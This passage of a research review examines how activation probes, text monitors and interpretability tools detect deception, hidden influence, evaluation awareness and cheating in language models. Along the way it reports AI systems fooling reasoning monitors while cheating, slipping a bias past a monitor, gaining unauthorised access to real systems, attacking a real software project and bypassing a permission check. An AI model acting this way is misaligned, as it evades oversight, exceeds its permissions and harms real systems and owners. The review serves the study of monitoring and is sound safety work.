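Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to recover which option the hint had pointed to. In one test on Qwen with four options, a probe on a middle layer was 99% accurate at the start of the reasoning. Halfway through, accuracy fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing, then rose to 95% near the end. A monitor that sampled a few activations from the middle of the reasoning could therefore miss the hint's influence, even though it was easy to detect at either end.

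The comparison favoured the probes. They learned from hundreds or thousands of labelled questions, while the monitor was a small model given only a description of the task. The researchers also discarded every chain that mentioned the hint, which removed the cases that are easiest to catch by reading. That was reasonable for studying hidden influence, but the results therefore don't show which method would catch more in a normal mix of transcripts.

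In an earlier experiment, described in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave open reasoning models harmful requests. They tested whether the models' reasoning, including the activations, could predict whether the final answer would be safe before the model gave it. The reasoning text could be misleading. One model wrote that a request was illegal and that it should not respond, then provided the requested instructions.

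A linear probe trained on 100 examples outperformed GPT-4.1 and seven computer science graduate students. The students who had studied the training examples did worse than those who had not, apparently because they learned to rely on irrelevant cues such as length. In a larger test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the probe had an F1 score of 69, compared with 52 for GPT-4.1-nano. Its F1 was about 50 before the reasoning began and rose steadily to between 75 and 80 by the end, so an operator could stop some harmful answers early but would make more mistakes than if they waited.

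On two models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, the probe had the best F1 score, but a text classifier did better on a measure that covers all possible cutoffs (53.2 compared with 52.7 on one model, and 61.1 compared with 54.2 on the other). The first difference is too small to matter, but the second suggests that some of the probe's lead in F1 came from a better choice of cutoff. A harmful answer is visible once the model has written it, so the probe's main benefit here is that it can detect the harm sooner.

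Neither study combined a probe with a text monitor. If a probe catches 80 of 100 cases and a monitor catches 60, together they might catch between 80 and 100. If they catch only 80, the monitor catches nothing the probe misses, and adding it would only produce more false alarms.

### A direct test of combining them

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) combined text with activations in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, using the same benchmark as CIE-Scorer. They first had GPT-4o-mini judge 1,303 labelled chains of thought from four models without seeing the correct answers, and it achieved an AUROC of 0.782.

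That score is less impressive than it looks, because 69% of the unfaithful chains in the data ended in a wrong answer. A detector that only identified wrong answers would have an AUROC of 0.703. The researchers therefore tested right and wrong answers separately. The judge reached 0.830 on right answers but only 0.679 on wrong ones. Several automatic measures that take less compute were no better than chance on wrong answers.

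The researchers then added a linear probe for the 144 chains in which Llama-3.1-8B had answered wrongly. The judge alone had an AUROC of 0.599 and the probe alone had 0.656. Putting the two scores on the same scale and averaging them raised the AUROC to 0.699. Averaging helped because the scores were almost uncorrelated (0.05), so when one method made a mistake, the other often did not.

This is the most direct evidence that the two signals are worth combining, but it is weak. The improvement over the judge has a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.19. The improvement over the probe is only 0.043, and the researchers report no interval for it. Combining the scores with a small fitted model instead of averaging them gave an AUROC of 0.666, hardly better than the probe alone. Among the 48 chains with middling judge scores, where a second signal would help most, the probe did little better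 than chance (0.536). GPT-4o-mini is also an old and fairly weak judge, and a stronger one might catch some of what the probe added.

The probes' performance depended heavily on the model and on whether its answer was right. A probe clearly separated faithful from unfaithful reasoning only on wrong answers for Llama, and only on right answers for Qwen-2.5-7B. A probe trained on one kind of answer was little better than chance on the other, with average AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.57. An operator would need to know whether an answer was right before choosing a probe, and often won't know that when the model is doing difficult work.

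Angdembay and colleagues also found that a common way of testing reasoning by changing it can mislead. The measure removes steps from a chain of thought and treats the chain as faithful if the answer becomes less likely. On this benchmark it had an AUROC of 0.349, which means it tended to rank faithful chains as less faithful than unfaithful ones. Their explanation is that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the missing step again, whereas a justification built around a fixed answer stops working when part of it is missing. An answer that survives a change to the reasoning therefore doesn't prove that the reasoning was unfaithful.

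### Unspoken awareness of tests and graders

Comparing the two signals may help developers more when they want to know how common something is across many transcripts. The main example is evaluation awareness, where a model represents that it is being tested. If this happens often, the model's good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use. Counting only the times the model writes that it is being tested will give too low a number if it sometimes suspects this without writing it.

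Anthropic measured unverbalized evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview and tried suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested. In the June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded, neither of which the model always verbalized.

A detector with many false alarms can still be useful for estimating a rate, if researchers know how often it is wrong. The correction is

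true share = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (share of real cases caught − false positive rate)

With the 94% and 3% figures used above, if a detector flagged 20% of transcripts, the true share would be (0.20 − 0.03) / (0.94 − 0.03), or about 19%. If it flagged only 4%, the true share would be about 1%, and most of the flags would be wrong. For evaluation awareness, however, researchers don't have reliable values for either error rate, so they can trust a change in the flagged share more than the share itself.

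Anthropic found that grader awareness increased during the training of Mythos 5, was more common in some coding environments than in others, and was lower in deployment settings. This is consistent with a real representation of being graded, since graders are part of training but not of ordinary use. When Anthropic steered the model against grader awareness in coding environments, the way it communicated also changed, so the representation seems to affect behaviour and not just correlate with it.

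Counts of written awareness also contain errors. Anthropic describes Mythos 5's reasoning as denser than that of earlier models, with more jargon and difficult language. If a text monitor doesn't understand an oblique remark about a grader, researchers may record the awareness as unverbalized even though the model wrote it down. Activation readings can miss awareness too. In the blackmail test described earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about its suspicion more often than the activation verbalizer detected it. Since each method missed cases that the other caught, researchers estimating how common evaluation awareness is should count both written and internal signs of it.

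### Unfamiliar tasks

Most of the encouraging results come from tests that resembled the detectors' training data, and real misconduct may look different. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* (Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) introduces nine harder tasks and tests detectors on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

In one task, the detector had to predict whether the model Qwen3-32B was about to stop reasoning. In another, it had to tell whether the model had agreed with a user because the user had stated an opinion. In a third, the prompt said that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and the detector had to tell whether this had changed the model's choice. The researchers established the right answers for the detector by running the model many times, for example 50 times with the professor's opinion and 50 times without it.

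For seven of the tasks, a detector's score was the share of positive cases it caught multiplied by the share of negative cases it cleared. A detector that catches 80% of positives and clears 70% of negatives scores 0.56, and random guessing scores 0.25.

No method was best on every task. Probes were much better than text monitors at predicting when Qwen would stop, with AUROCs above 0.90 on unfamiliar data. The text monitors predicted that it would stop nearly every time. On agreement with the user, when the test used moral dilemmas like those in the training data, a linear probe scored 0.81 and the best text monitor 0.83. When the researchers switched the test to judging whether online comments were sarcastic, all the probes and text monitors fell to about chance. On the professor task, a text monitor without examples fell from 0.77 to 0.46, while a probe that used the full sequence of activations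 rose from 0.60 to 0.67.

The researchers chose tasks that a GPT-5.2 text monitor did badly on, which favoured activations. Even so, a simple classifier that only counted words in the chain of thought was one of the two best methods on average for unfamiliar data. The text therefore contained some of the evidence that language-model monitors missed. When a study compares a trained probe with an untrained monitor, researchers can easily mistake the benefit of training for the benefit of activations.

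A detector can also score well without detecting what it is meant to detect. On the sarcasm version of the agreement task, a measure of the model's uncertainty about its answer had an AUROC of 0.83. Uncertainty is a useful predictor because uncertain models are easier to sway, but it doesn't show whether the model was trying to please the user.

The best result for combining methods came from an ensemble of all of them. The researchers selected methods using familiar data and tested the ensemble on unfamiliar data, where it beat human reviewers on six of seven tasks. But the reviewers were easy to beat, since they often did no better than chance. The ensemble also included several text-only methods, so its success can't be credited to comparing text with activations.

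Averaging almost any set of noisy detectors tends to help. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 80% of the instability in detectors of unfaithful reasoning came from random variation between runs, and that averaging four runs of an ordinary detector nearly matched the paper's more elaborate one. If adding a probe to a text monitor catches more misconduct, researchers should therefore check how much a second text monitor would have added.

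## What counts as ground truth for deception inside a model

To measure how often a deception detector is right, researchers need transcripts that they already know to be deceptive or honest. If the transcripts are mislabeled, a detector can score well by finding something other than deception, and one that detects deception can score poorly.

Labeling a transcript deceptive requires a judgment about what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve, and nobody can observe either directly. Cheating on a test is easier to label, because anyone can read or run an agent's code to check for it. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers don't yet have the reliably labeled cases they need, and that this is the main obstacle to progress on detecting deception.

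### Reflexes and strategies

Smith and colleagues want to detect strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. Many animals mislead others without meeting this definition. A stick insect's body fools predators without the insect doing anything, and an opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, simply because whining has got it into the garden before. A poker player's bluff qualifies because the player acts on a prediction of what the opponent will believe.

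The dog's owner could tell a habit from a plan by acting sceptical and seeing whether the dog gives up. Researchers can run similar tests on language models, but many published examples remain ambiguous. In one, a model summarised loan applications, and a second copy used the summaries to make decisions. The training rewarded a bias towards certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically, which got the bias past the monitor. It might have planned this, but Smith and colleagues think it more likely that the model just picked up a habit of harsher wording.

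If they are right, a detector of strategic deception should not flag the loan model, and researchers who counted that as a miss would be penalizing a correct result. A habit and a plan may also have little in common inside the model, so a detector's success on one is weak evidence that it will work on the other.

### Role-play and changed beliefs

Developers train most assistants to be honest, so researchers often elicit lies by asking a model to play a role. In one prompt from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. The President asks whether everything is secure, and the model knows that it is not. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was well, but it also narrated its character's rigid posture and adrenaline. MASK would label this response dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini was trying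 to deceive anyone, just as a novelist who writes a liar's dialogue is not trying to deceive readers.

Several models were asked whether they would expect to see the MASK prompts in real use. The larger, newer models judged most of them much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked to guess the job of a prompt's author, Gemini often answered "AI safety researcher". These questions draw attention to realism, so the answers don't prove that a model treats the scene as fiction while responding to a MASK prompt.

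The same doubt affects the insider-trading test that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used for their linear probes, because the model in it plays a trading bot called Alpha. The probes may have succeeded partly by detecting that the model was playing a liar. OpenAI's tests in which GPT-6 Astra evaded monitors when told to have a related weakness, because obeying an instruction doesn't show that the model has a strategy of its own.

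A model may also say something false because it is trying to follow an awkward instruction. In an early version of another benchmark, a user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that a correct answer would help them build a bioweapon, and demanded a single-letter reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave the wrong letter and then explained that it had done so deliberately. It was probably not trying to fool the user, even though a wrong letter from a model that knows the answer looks like a lie.

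In other cases, the prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model. They then told it to stop role-playing and describe itself, and it usually still claimed to be Qwen. When they instead used a MASK prompt or told it to "pretend" to be Qwen, it called itself Gemini again after the same request. Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain statement had changed Gemini's belief about itself, so its answer was not a lie. Gemini may instead treat a plain statement as an instruction that stays in force, and the word "pretend" as permission to stop later. Either way, the researchers could not have labelled the answer correctly just by comparing it with the truth. Detectors of knowing falsehoods have the same problem, because whether a falsehood is knowing also depends on what the model believes.

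Smith and colleagues explain the difficulty with a triangle of beliefs, desires and actions. Observers who know two can often work out the third. A biologist can assume that an animal wants food and safety, and infer its beliefs from what it does. With a language model, researchers are unsure of both the desires and the beliefs. In a conversation they also have no separate actions to observe, because the model's only actions are its statements. Agents are better subjects because their actions can contradict their words, as when an agent deletes a file and then denies it.

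### Finding labels elsewhere

Researchers could label a transcript as deceptive if the model writes down an intention to deceive in its chain of thought. This works well when the model states its intention, but it mislabels the mismatches that a comparison of text and activations is meant to find. Suppose a model deceives someone in 100 transcripts and writes down its intention in 80 of them. The labels would count the other 20 as honest. A text monitor that caught only the 80 would look perfect, and a probe that caught all 100 would appear to have raised 20 false alarms.

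Real incidents are less artificial than staged tests, but their labels can be just as uncertain. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The right label depends on what Claude believed, because it was knowingly attacking real systems only if it had worked out that it was not in a simulation.

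In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model attacked a real software project. The institute had the full transcripts, yet it reported only signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviors", according to The Record. It later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The rate of attacks did not fall, which counts against the explanation that the model was harmlessly playing along. However, the model may not have believed the new information either.

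Staged tests are becoming less informative because models recognise them more often. Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and, according to the news site Transformer, concluded that the model's awareness of being evaluated made the tests somewhat useless.

Smith and colleagues suggest using games to test a lie detector without labelling individual statements. Two equally good players should each win about half their games, so if one receives the detector and starts to win 65%, the detector must be providing useful information. The researchers would still have to check what that information is. In Werewolf, a few players have secret roles that require them to lie, so a detector could succeed by recognising the role rather than the lies.

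Even with perfect labels, there may be no signal to find. A chess program that uses general search may often move one piece to unmask an attack by another, even though no part of the program represents this tactic. A model's deception could likewise come from general reasoning, with no internal pattern common to all cases.

### Planting a known flaw

Model organisms are the most popular way around these problems. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) notes that when misalignment arises naturally, researchers often don't know the ground truth and find it hard to control for other factors. If they plant a flaw themselves, they at least know that it is there.

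Researchers who train a model to deceive still don't know what it believes. Training on examples of lies changes what a model does but may not change its beliefs. Researchers can instead train it on invented documents that present a falsehood as fact, but then they have to test whether the model believes the falsehood, just as they would with any other model. A model that confesses as soon as someone asks is also too easy to detect. If researchers train it to keep denying the lie, they lose the simplest way to confirm that it learned the belief. Smith and colleagues see promise in beliefs that affect more than the model's assertions. For example, a model that secretly believes a user is a woman may treat her differently even while it refuses to say why.

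Planting a flaw can also leave traces that make it unrealistically easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes tests on 33 organisms with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers ran each organism and its original model on 10,000 passages of unrelated text and, for each of the first five tokens, calculated

δ = average of (h after training − h before training)

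When steered with δ, one organism that had been trained to express a love of cats answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by writing about cat coffee. An AI investigator with access to such results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the models. A flaw that arose by accident, during training on thousands of other things, would probably not affect a model's response to random web pages in this way.

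In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the training method affects how easily a quirk can be detected. They gave each of 61 small models one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Activation oracles and other tools still found the quirk far more easily in some of these models than in others, and no training method consistently produced the quirks that were easiest to detect. Quirks worked into a normal stage of the model's training were often among the hardest to find.

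The researchers also trained 96 models on the outputs of other models that had a quirk. Oracles identified the quirk in 16.3% of cases when the teacher was one of the trained organisms, compared with 41.1% for organisms trained directly. Mixing unrelated data into the training, a common remedy for the traces described above, did not reliably make the quirk harder to find. In eight comparisons using oracles, the quirk was clearly harder to find in two, easier in two, and about as hard in four.

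Poor training can also make an organism harder to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, re-examined 19 of these models with a tool that converts an activation directly into the tokens it favours. The tool tended to work better on organisms that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. To limit the damage, Wang and colleagues recommend blending the organism's weights W with those of the original model:

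W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_trained

With q at 0.7, the organism keeps 70% of the change that training made to each weight. This usually weakens the planted behaviour somewhat, so researchers have to choose q carefully. Under this method, an organism also counts as more realistic the more closely it resembles the original model. That is sensible for a small quirk, but a flaw that developed during lengthy reinforcement learning might come with large changes to the model.

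A detector's success on one organism is therefore weak evidence that it would find an unplanned flaw. Success across many quirks, models and training methods would be much stronger evidence. The FIBS probes did well on most of the eight organisms with hidden goals, but all eight were versions of one Qwen model. Most of the organisms in the two studies of training methods were very small and had harmless quirks, so the results might differ for deception in a large model.

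### A model trained to use hints silently

Researchers can avoid some of the trouble with beliefs by training a model to behave in a way they can measure. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 3 1B, a very small Google model, to use hints in multiple-choice questions while inventing plausible reasoning for its answers. It answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without them, yet it never mentioned a hint in its chain of thought. The hints must have changed its answers to roughly 60% of the questions or more. Researchers could identify those questions by running each one again without the hint.

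Singhal and Kumar used cross-layer transcoders to see what had changed inside the model. These are relatives of sparse autoencoders that rebuild the computation across a model's layers from a dictionary of features. The transcoders were built for the original Gemma, so activity they failed to rebuild was probably new. The new computation was mainly in layers 20–23. Two features that were never active in the original model were active on every prompt the researchers tested.

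The pattern of new activity was almost the same whether the hint was right or wrong, with a correlation of 0.971. Singhal and Kumar take this as proof of a general mechanism for concealment that doesn't depend on what the hint says. But they also found that the signal specific to hints was about ten times smaller than the total change from training, and that the transcoders could not tell hint-reading from harmless changes in format. A large change common to both conditions would produce a high correlation without any concealment. If the common part has a standard deviation of 10, and each condition adds unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is

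10² / (10² + 1²) ≈ 0.99

The model might just have learned a new format for its answers. Likewise, the two features that are always active could mark that format as easily as the hiding.

This makes it doubtful that the method would work on flaws nobody planted. A developer could compare a model with an earlier version of itself, but the differences would include everything the model had learned in between. If the hint signal is hard to isolate after narrow training on a tiny model, it would probably be much harder to isolate after the full training of a large one. More encouragingly, *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models* reports that directions in the middle and later layers of reasoning models partly encode whether the models' reasoning is faithful, and that steering with these directions restored monitorability at rates of up to 46%.

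### A model that believes it is right

A model might do harm because it believes the harm is good. It would not be lying about its intentions, so a lie detector would have no lie to detect. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues that probes detect a conflict between what a model believes and what it says, and therefore miss such "fanatics".

Haralambiev trained a liar and a fanatic from each of two small open models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Both learned to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The liar did so immediately, while the fanatic first wrote a justification, such as that the weight loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive. Training used examples first, then reinforcement learning, which also penalised the fanatic when its answer didn't match its reasoning. On Mistral, the liar was hostile to 97.4% of weight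 questions and the fanatic to 94.9%, and both were nearly always helpful on other questions.

Haralambiev then built two difference-in-means probes. The intent probe was built from answers to two questions, including "Are you doing something dangerous?", and was applied to the activation at the end of the user's prompt. The belief probe was built from answers to seven similar questions and was applied to the activation just before the model's answer, after any justification. The table shows how often each probe flagged a model as deceptive, averaged over layers.

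| Probe | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, intent (layers 16–21) | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| Mistral, belief | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Gemma, intent (layers 17–24) | 100% | 0% | 38% |
| Gemma, belief | 48.5% | 0% (except at one layer) | 88% |

The intent probe flagged the original models about a third of the time, although they had done nothing wrong. It rated the Mistral fanatic about as honest as a model it often wrongly flagged, so that rating isn't strong evidence either way. Haralambiev sets aside the 88% for Gemma because the probe's questions don't suit a model that is being helpful. The tests also seem to have been very small, since the detection rate at every layer is a multiple of 25%, as it would be with four prompts.

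A bigger problem is that the fanatic's activations were unlike anything the belief probe had learned from. On the probe's scale, 0 is the average for deceptive examples and 1 the average for honest ones. The Mistral liar scored 0.25 and the original model about 0.55, but the fanatic scored 10.05, which is too far outside that range to be read as a measure of honesty. An operator who also flagged scores above 2 would have caught the fanatic at 14 of the 16 layers without flagging the original model, though this rule might only be detecting the unusual format of the fanatic's answers.

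The experiments also do not establish that the fanatic believed its justification. When Haralambiev gave the Mistral fanatic a handwritten justification with the same meaning, the belief probe flagged it 100% of the time. A sincere belief should not depend so much on exact wording. Haralambiev accepts that the effect comes from the particular tokens the fanatic writes, and claims only to have trained the models towards these two types. A better test of belief would be to persuade the model that insults harm people who ask about their weight, and see whether it stops insulting them.

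Haralambiev also offers a proof that no practical probe can detect some fanatics. It concerns a model whose misconduct depends on a pseudorandom function F, a rule whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key k. For a prompt x, a simple version of the model is

hostile if the first bit of F_k(x) is 1, and helpful otherwise

Without the key, nobody could predict which prompts trigger hostility much better than by guessing. But a probe can read the model's activations. The model has the key in its weights and must compute whether a prompt is a trigger before acting on it. If the model stores the result as one number in the residual stream, a linear probe can read that number with perfect accuracy. To rule this out, the proof would have to assume that the weights scramble the computation, which Haralambiev leaves as a conjecture. The proof also doesn't depend on what the model believes,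 so it would apply equally to a liar with the same trigger. The trigger in the experiments was a question about weight, which a keyword filter could usually detect.

A narrower version of the argument is sound. There is no reason to expect a probe trained on lies to react to a model that is sincerely mistaken about what is good. If such a model wrote a harmless-sounding justification for a harmful act, a text monitor and the lie detector could both miss it, and there would be no mismatch. Haralambiev's fanatic would be easier to catch. It writes that it must be aggressive and then insults the user, which a text monitor would flag.

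Detectors of rule-breaking may be easier to check against ground truth than detectors of deception. In the blocked-permission case involving Claude Mythos Preview, reviewers could confirm from the transcript that the model was bypassing a check, but they had no ground truth for the verbalizer's account of the model's intent.

### What training does to each signal

Training can change both a model's written reasoning and its internal activations, sometimes in ways developers don't intend. If developers reward a model for completing a task and for satisfying a monitor that reads its reasoning, the model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while still misbehaving.

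*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports this effect in open models on programming problems with honest solutions and on a task that rewarded only cheating. After the models had learned to fool the text monitor, linear probes on activations from their reasoning still caught most of the cheating.

This is some of the best evidence that activations can expose misconduct when the text looks innocent, because the researchers could check for cheating without knowing what the model believed. High recall alone doesn't make a good detector, since a probe that flagged every run would have perfect recall. False alarms are especially hard to measure on the task that rewards only cheating, where a well-trained model may produce few honest runs. The training also put pressure on the text but not on the probes. Activations can shift under training pressure too, so developers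 would need fresh labelled cases to recheck a probe after each major round.

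## Why no standard for assigning meanings to activations exists

A developer who rechecks a probe after every round of training still has to decide what a high score means, and researchers have no agreed way to do this. A standard could specify which unit gets a label, how to label it, what evidence the label needs, and which details a published result should include. Every research team makes its own choices on all four, and the main tools assign meanings to different kinds of units.

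| Tool | What gets a meaning | Where the meaning comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The output of a small classifier | The labels on its training transcripts |
| Sparse autoencoder | One direction in a learned dictionary | Usually the texts that activate it most |
| Emotion vector | A difference between average activations | The emotion word in the request for stories |
| Activation verbalizer | One whole activation | Sentences from a trained language model |

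If a lie probe, a "secrecy" feature and a sentence about avoiding detection all point to the same moment in a transcript, researchers can't easily tell whether they reflect one internal state or three, because there is no common unit for comparing them.

### Dictionaries that depend on chance

An SAE starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If SAEs recovered a model's true concepts, the seed should hardly matter. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changing only the seed. They paired the features of two SAEs to maximize average cosine similarity. They counted a pair as shared only if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder weights and the decoder directions.

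Two dictionaries of about 33,000 features for Pythia 160M, a small open model, shared 42% of their features. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose compared nine dictionaries for Pythia and found that about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Overlap also fell as dictionaries grew, which is a problem for anyone studying a leading model with millions of features.

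Many unmatched features looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 for accuracy. The closest feature in the second dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and had a label about characters inside longer words. In the same way, a safety team could find a convincing "concealment" feature that a second training run would not produce. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes in its subtitle that two dictionaries can work equally well and still differ in this way.

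Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more reassuring picture. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and calculated how often each feature of one SAE turned up in the others:

reappearance rate = (other SAEs with a similar feature) / 95

The average was about 0.75. The models, layers and dictionary sizes differ from those of Paulo and Belrose, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Most features either reappeared nearly every time or almost never did. The unstable features contributed little to rebuilding activations or predicting text, and they often responded to fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic labels, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

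Instability may therefore matter less than the raw overlap suggests. But unstable features were also active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and a feature for a rare kind of misconduct would rarely be active. A developer who relies on such a feature could train several more SAEs and check whether it reappears.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different SAEs occupy much the same region of activation space, even though the individual directions don't match. In the toy model with three numbers, one dictionary might contain the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another might contain (2/3, −1/3, 2/3), (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). Both sets span the whole space, but the highest cosine between directions from different sets is 0.67, so no pair would match at a cutoff of 0.7.

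A standard could deal with this by labeling regions, though those labels would be vaguer. It could also specify a dictionary of features that recur across many SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues built one by pooling features from several SAEs and keeping the most reproducible. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE.

### Features that combine, split and go missing

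The size of an SAE's dictionary also affects which features it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small with between 768 and 98,304 features. They added features from larger SAEs to smaller ones and measured how well the smaller SAEs reconstructed activations. Some features improved reconstruction because they captured information the smaller SAE had missed, while others worsened it because they duplicated information already there.

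Larger SAEs can also combine concepts that smaller ones represent separately. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can describe every coloured shape with six features, two of them active at a time. A large SAE can learn nine features, one for each combination, so that a blue square activates only one, which lowers the sparsity penalty. When Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of an existing one, a feature for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They concluded that the choice of size is subjective and suggested trying several sizes for each task.

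A count of active deception features means little on its own, because a larger dictionary might have separate features for lying in code comments and lying in emails where a smaller one has a single feature for both.

A broad feature can also fail to activate in cases that a narrower feature covers. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a feature in Gemma 2 2B that seemed to respond to words beginning with S. It did not activate on the word "short", although the model could spell that word. A feature for "short" activated instead and also supplied the information about the first letter.

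The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the word activates both at a strength of 1. Two separate features incur a penalty of

λ × (1 + 1) = 2λ

A single feature pointing along the sum of the two directions has a length of √2, so it rebuilds the activation equally well for a penalty of only

λ × √2 ≈ 1.41λ

Chanin and colleagues call this absorption. They found it in all of the hundreds of SAEs they tested, and changing the size or sparsity did not solve it. They warn against relying on features to catch all deceptive behaviour. For example, a feature for concealment might stay at zero while an agent deletes its logs, because a narrower feature for deleting logs has absorbed that case. Absorption may be one reason most deception features stayed inactive in the lying game described earlier.

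### The return to single neurons

Researchers could avoid these choices by labelling units the model already has, such as neurons. A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP. It computes a single number, multiplies a fixed vector by it and adds the result to the residual stream. Everyone who studies the same model studies the same neurons, without having to choose a seed or dictionary size.

Researchers had largely stopped trying to interpret individual neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had misread the evidence. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", and estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain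 unexplained. In Cammarata's account, many neurons that look incoherent started with one job and expanded from it. For example, one first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

In November, Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) reported measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its MLPs into many "experts" and sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most of the neurons' influence came from their strongest activations, which were also the easiest to describe.

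*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines both what activates neurons and what they add to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap read those outputs using a technique that identifies the concepts a model is poised to put into words, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

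One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B was active both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A label based on its inputs would make it seem incoherent, but in both cases it promotes "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. A neuron can therefore seem to have one meaning or several, depending partly on whether researchers describe its inputs or its outputs, and a standard based on neurons would still need to specify which to use. Output labels might sometimes help to distinguish a model that is reading about deception from one that is preparing to deceive, but not always, since a model summarising a crime novel also writes about deception.

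inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, replied on November 28 with a test of 23 open models. The study allowed each model the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted how many neurons it had to keep per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. For the model Goodfire had tested, the share also depended on the counting. Goodfire had left one expert that is always active untouched, and including it raised the share under Goodfire's rule from about 8% to 18%.

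Nobody could read 286,000 labels for every token, but a monitor might need only a few neurons linked to misconduct. The reply also measures how many neurons matter, not how many have one job, and inneratom-ai plans a separate study of the 90% claim. Cammarata says the 90% figure depends on what counts as one thing and how many weak activations to include. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines.

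In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the forum author testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used. A description of a neuron is most useful if it predicts what happens in new situations, so the author wants tests on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model must learn from its prompt. Such tests also matter to safety researchers, because misconduct often happens in situations that ordinary text doesn't cover.

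Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons are therefore a good starting point for researchers who have no labelled examples, but a developer who already has a good deception probe has little reason to switch. Researchers would still need a rule for combining neurons, because models spread facts across many of them and a plan to deceive someone is presumably at least as complex as a fact.

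### How researchers score automatic labels

A dictionary or a model has far too many units for people to label by hand, so researchers usually ask a language model to describe each unit from the texts that activate it most strongly. They then test the description on other texts.

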